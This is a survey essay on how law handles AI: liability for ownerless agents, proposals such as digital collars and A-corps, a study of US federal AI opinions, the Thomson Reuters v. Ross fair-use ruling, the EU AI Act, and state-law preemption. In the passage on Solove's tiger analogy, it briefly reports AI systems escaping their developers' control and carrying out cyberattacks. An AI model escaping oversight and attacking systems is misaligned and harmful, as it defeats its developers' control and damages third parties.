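Agency law makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and it works well when a business openly uses an AI agent to serve its customers. It doesn't help when the agent has no principal, meaning a person or business it acts for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that agency law could also let operators escape liability by failing to control their agents, because liability depends on how much control the principal exercises. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

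Other scholars think that talk of a gap gives people an excuse. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, treat AI systems as agents without legal personality, whose conduct courts can attribute to identifiable human principals. *Acting with AI* (2026) calls it a fiction that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of human accountability, and notes that tort law has long divided liability among several parties. Under joint and several liability, a victim may collect the full damages from any one wrongdoer. The warehouse might therefore recover in full from a server company that had ignored warnings about the account. These are good answers to an operator who blames the AI, but they don't help a victim who cannot find anyone at fault.

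### Collars and corporations

Boddy and colleagues take their remedies from medieval England, where the Charter of the Forest and related laws treated dogs and wolves according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. An AI agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar", an identification that lists its capabilities and names its responsible principal. An agent without an owner could incorporate, which would give it a legal identity so that people could sue it. It would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. The proposal relies on ownerless agents choosing to incorporate because they would otherwise lack access.

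Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also propose a kind of corporation, but with a human owner. AI systems would run the "A-corp", and each of its legal acts would have to carry a digital certificate that can be traced to the owner. Unlike Balkin, they think allocating duties among humans is not enough, because people cannot watch everything their agents do. They want penalties that reach the AI systems themselves, by taking money and computing power the systems need for their goals. They also argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, which is a problem for the plan of Boddy and colleagues. A forgotten agent has no money for insurance, and an agent that gets in through an unchanged password does not identify itself first.

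The collar is still the more persuasive half of the proposal, because the law of motoring already works this way. A driver who injures a pedestrian is liable under the same negligence rule as a cyclist, but the pedestrian can often find the driver and collect damages only because statutes written for motor vehicles require number plates and insurance. A similar statute for AI agents would leave tort law as it is while helping victims find and collect from whoever is liable. It could even satisfy Dickinson's demand for modest change, though not his preference for rules that name no technology. Its success would depend on websites and server companies refusing agents without identification, which is the kind of regulation through code that Lessig described.

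### Doubts about the question

In *The Law of the European Horse*, De Conca (2025), an Italian legal scholar in Amsterdam, says "Everyone and No One" won the original argument. She thinks Easterbrook was right about dilettantism, because scholars of technology regulation, herself included, borrow from sociology and philosophy without the training. She also thinks Lessig was right that the field is necessary. Her reason is that digital technologies keep raising similar problems, not that the internet is special. She argues that lawyers who meet each problem only within contract or criminal law will keep working out the same solutions from scratch.

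She argues that Europeans adopted an American debate that does not fit their situation. Their scholars must choose between a "horizontal" approach, which studies regulation across the European Union, and a "vertical" one, which studies how technology fits into one country's law, because few have time for both. Her example is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which would have let courts presume fault when a defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage that occurred. This suits German law, where liability can depend on breach of a specific duty, but raises doubts in France, where liability rests on a broad general clause. Easterbrook's advice to learn the general rules is therefore harder to follow in Europe, where those rules differ from country to country and much of the law on technology comes from the EU.

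*What lies outside the law of the horse?* (February 2026), an essay in the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, builds on De Conca's article to ask what now falls outside technology law. Criminal lawyers deal with automated systems, and evidence lawyers with digital records. If handling technical facts made someone a technology lawyer, nearly all lawyers would qualify and the label would be useless. The essay instead defines the field by how its members frame questions. They put technology at the centre, while other scholars treat it as one of the facts. Those other scholars need some technical literacy, but not an expert's knowledge. The essay illustrates this with a remark by Arrigo Sacchi, a football manager who had never played professionally and who said he hadn't realised that a jockey must first have been a horse.

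This distinction fits the warehouse case. A tort scholar might ask who should bear a loss when the wrongdoer has disappeared, and treat AI agents as one example alongside hit-and-run drivers. A scholar of law and technology would ask why the agent was untraceable and whether a different design would have left a trail. The tort scholar could propose a compensation fund without knowing how agents work, but a digital collar would be hard to design without that knowledge.

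## What courts, legislatures and law schools have done

Legal scholars have mostly argued about what general law could do with AI. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines how American judges have handled AI. In April 2026, Yu and Hutson searched the US government's public archive for federal court opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and found 727. They read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. They developed categories by reading small batches, then had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, sort the rest. Its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 50.

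The largest group, 217 opinions, concerns AI in legal work, mostly cases in which litigants filed documents written with its help. Among the other 342 opinions, 135 concern intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 38 negligence and other harmful conduct, 22 discrimination and 18 competition. Companies were the defendants in about three quarters of these 342.

Yu and Hutson found that courts decided AI disputes mainly under existing doctrines and statutes. In one group of lawsuits, passengers sued Uber over sexual assaults. A machine learning model had flagged one ride as high-risk, but the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger. A court does not need a special law of AI to decide how a careful company would respond to such a flag.

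Some kinds of harm seldom appear in the opinions. Yu and Hutson compared their categories with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up about 15 per cent of the incidents, but discrimination is the subject of only 4 per cent of the opinions. Safety failures and system limitations make up 26 per cent of the incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Intellectual property is common in the opinions but barely appears in the database. The comparison is rough, because one person matched the two sets of categories and the database depends on what people report. The study also leaves out state courts, which hear most American tort cases.

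Yu and Hutson add that many claims end before a judge considers whether the AI did any harm, though they don't count how many. A plaintiff may have no concrete injury, have sued in the wrong place, or have agreed to arbitration in the small print. One of their examples is *Force v. Facebook*, in which victims of terrorism argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted content linked to the attacks. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided what the algorithm had caused.

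Supporters of general law can cite the study because courts have handled hundreds of AI disputes with existing law. They can add that Section 230, a special statute for the internet, kept ordinary tort law from applying in *Force*. Supporters of AI-specific law can answer that standing and arbitration are general rules and also block claims. They can also cite the missing discrimination cases. Some civil rights laws require a plaintiff to prove intent to discriminate, which is hard when the decision came from a model that nobody can fully explain. The evidence that courts can decide AI disputes under general law is stronger than the evidence that this law reaches the people AI has harmed.

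### An ordinary copyright case

The best example for those who favor applying general law to AI is a September 2026 ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The court ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, had infringed copyright by training its AI on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

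Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Nobody owns copyright in the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims it in the headnotes. Ross wanted a search engine that would answer a plain-language question with passages from opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

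Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote, only public court opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how the court dealt with this under the usual four factors:

- On the purpose of the use, the court looked past the training to the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and so did Ross.
- The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.
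- On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that Ross had not needed any of them, since it could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote.
- The effect on the market counted against Ross because it was selling a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself as one, and some law firms had switched.

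Little of this depends on AI. A court could have reasoned in much the same way if Ross had paid clerks to compile a printed index from the headnotes and sold it to Westlaw's customers. The judges had to understand how the training worked, but they learned that from the evidence, as judges do in cases about bridges or surgery.

The ruling leaves the larger question open, because Ross's system wrote nothing new. A company that trains a chatbot on novels has a better argument about purpose, since a chatbot doesn't substitute for a novel the way one legal search engine substitutes for another. The company can also argue that it needs the books, because no free collection offers the same range of modern prose. The market factor is harder to predict, because a model may write thousands of romances that compete with those it learned from without copying a sentence from any of them.

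Two federal judges in California had already disagreed about that kind of competition in June 2025, though both held that the training before them was fair use. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint about schools teaching children to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought that flooding the market with AI-generated works would often make training unlawful, but found that the authors had offered too little evidence of it. The judges applied the same four statutory factors, so the law on AI still has the uncertainty that Easterbrook found in the law on photocopying.

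Readers of the *Ross* opinion also disagree. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues for copyright owners, whose trade group published it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in other AI lawsuits. In early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled.

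### Slow courts and escaped tigers

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and the appeal ended five years after that. In the Lawfare article *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that delays like this affect who wins, using the example of the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In the first months of 2026, the list of filings in that case grew from number 1,082 to number 1,266, which was an argument over one expert's deposition. Over about the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

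Wilf-Townsend thinks judges will hesitate to declare training unlawful once so much of the economy depends on it. Fair use law is loose enough for them to write a plausible opinion either way, so the size of the industry may determine the outcome. He hopes the AI companies win, which makes his complaint about the process more credible. *Ross* is weak evidence against his view, because the defendant had been out of business for years and the court could rule against it without endangering anyone's investment.

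Delay can also hurt AI companies. Hospitals that do not know who will be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one. Wilf-Townsend recommends that lawmakers rely more on agency rules, clear safe harbours and outside auditors, and that judges move faster. He concedes that Congress is hardly responsive, which weakens the case for turning to legislation. Judges can act quickly when they choose to, as one did in blocking the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

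Solove (2026), a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* that American law already treats AI as exceptional by excusing it from rules that apply to nearly everything else. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper must pay even if the keeper was careful. When AI systems escaped their developers' control and carried out cyberattacks in 2026, Solove noticed that news coverage focused more on the AI's power than on the companies' responsibility. He also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

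Solove overstates how much AI companies escape, since Yu and Hutson found hundreds of opinions in which companies were defendants. But his comparison of AI to a tiger shows that "apply general law" is incomplete advice, because general tort law contains both negligence and strict liability for keepers of wild animals, and somebody has to decide which one fits AI. His example also supports special legislation. Congress responded to private tiger parks with the Big Cat Public Safety Act, which bans most private ownership of big cats, and few people think tort law made the Act unnecessary.

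### Europe's AI statute

The European Union has gone furthest in writing law for AI. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the web. It puts duties on people who make or use AI for sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

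Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A court could not do most of this in a negligence suit, because somebody must normally have been hurt before the suit can succeed.

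The Act's history also supports Easterbrook's warning about obsolete statutes. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add a chapter on these models before passing the Act. If ChatGPT had appeared a year or two later, Europe could have had a new AI statute with no rules for the models behind chatbots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

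Even this statute relies on general law. It requires a copyright policy, but the rules on copying works for data mining are in a 2019 directive, which allows such copying unless the owner has opted out. A European lawyer advising an AI company must therefore know both the statute and copyright law.

### Easterbrook's distinction as a legal test

American states have passed many smaller laws. In 2025 legislators in all fifty states introduced AI bills, and 38 states adopted about a hundred measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. These measures cover subjects such as faked images of candidates, chatbots for children and state agencies' use of AI. AI companies complain that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and their allies in Washington have proposed that federal law override state laws.

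These proposals would write Easterbrook's distinction between general laws and technology-specific laws into statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban would have exempted requirements in a "generally applicable" law if the law treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. California could still have enforced its fraud law against a company that used a chatbot to cheat customers, but not its 2025 statute requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans.

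Many statutes are harder to classify. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, does not mention AI, but Yu and Hutson found that it comes up repeatedly in AI cases. The act requires a company to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and lets people sue for a fixed sum if the company doesn't. Users have sued the dating service Bumble over face scans used to verify accounts, and a driver sued a trucking company over video that an AI system used to monitor employees.

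Illinois could argue that the act is generally applicable because a fingerprint clock and a face recognition system both need consent. A face recognition company could reply that only AI can pick one face out of millions of photographs, so there is no comparable non-AI system for the law to treat the same way. It could add that a statute about scanning faces is organized around a technology, regardless of its wording. Both arguments are reasonable. A Senate compromise would have added a second question, whether a general law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the company might well win on that even if it lost on general applicability.

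Courts' experience with the phrase "generally applicable" isn't encouraging. The Supreme Court has long asked whether a law is generally applicable in religious freedom cases. During the coronavirus pandemic, the justices split over whether to compare a limit on worship at home with the rules for shops and hairdressers. A court applying the phrase to AI would also have to choose its comparisons. Legislators could also avoid the override by rewriting an AI statute to cover all software, which might burden many people who had caused no problem.

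The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for an override that, like the ban, would exempt generally applicable laws. Congress has not enacted one, so states can keep enforcing their AI laws unless a court stops them. If Congress does make general applicability the test, companies will be able to use a preference for general rules, like that of Huddleston and Dickinson, to defeat a state statute.

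### One word for two technologies

An AI-specific law also has to define AI. A 2025 review collected 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. The EU's definition covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An older US federal definition lists predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content, because its drafters were thinking of systems that score and sort people. Legislators had to add "content" when AI began producing essays and pictures.

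Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that the problem goes beyond wording. A predictive system learns one task from examples with known answers, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. An auditor can test it on new examples and check whether it treats groups of people differently. A generative model learns general patterns by filling in missing words or parts of images. People then use it for purposes its developer may never have considered, so an auditor has no single task to test.

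The two kinds of AI also raise different legal problems. A lender's scoring system mostly raises questions of fairness and privacy. A generative model's output can also defame someone, imitate an artist or help a user understand a dangerous pathogen, and each of those problems requires different experts. Responsibility is also harder to trace for generative models. The company that builds a scoring system usually knows its customer's purpose, but the developer of a general model may sell it to another company, which adapts it for a third. Under product liability law, responsibility normally depends on whether a component or the finished product was defective, which may have no clear answer when adapting the component changes it.

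Wang and Barocas conclude that regulators should usually target uses and their consequences rather than particular technologies. They warn that companies redesign products to escape technical definitions. When the EU regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. The same could happen with the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough for the Act's strictest duties if training it took more than a set amount of computation. A developer may find a way to build an equally capable model with less.

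This is close to Easterbrook's position, but Wang and Barocas allow an exception for severe and plausible dangers that come from the technology itself, when neutral rules would not work and special rules would do more good than harm. They compare such dangers to those of nuclear power, where nobody would rely on lawsuits after a meltdown. Their argument therefore supports narrow statutes about particular dangers better than it supports a general law of AI. If lending software and chatbots need different tests, experts and rules, the word "AI" is a poor guide to what a statute should cover.

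### Courses and commentaries

Law schools have been quick to teach AI anyway. In an American Bar Association survey from early 2024, 55 per cent of the 29 schools that replied offered classes devoted to AI. The sample is small, and schools with such classes were probably more likely to reply. In 2025 Case Western Reserve University's law school began requiring first-year students to earn a certificate in AI. Part of the demand is for training in how to use AI tools. The 217 opinions about AI in legal work help explain that demand, since many involve AI-written filings that judges had to examine.

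Teaching lawyers to use AI is different from teaching AI law, much as a course on riding would differ from one on horse sales. Books on AI law now exist too, including the open casebook that assigns Lessig's article. The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which explains how to read the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models, is a more specialized sign that a field is forming. It gives lawyers who work on those rules a shared reference book, as tax and competition lawyers have long had.

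These courses and books show that students and lawyers want help with AI, but not that AI law has unifying principles. Goldman's practical defence of cyberlaw courses applies to them too. Casper's test, that a course should illuminate the entire law, is harder to meet. For example, a commentary on the rules for general-purpose models can be indispensable to a lawyer in Brussels without helping a contract lawyer understand contracts.
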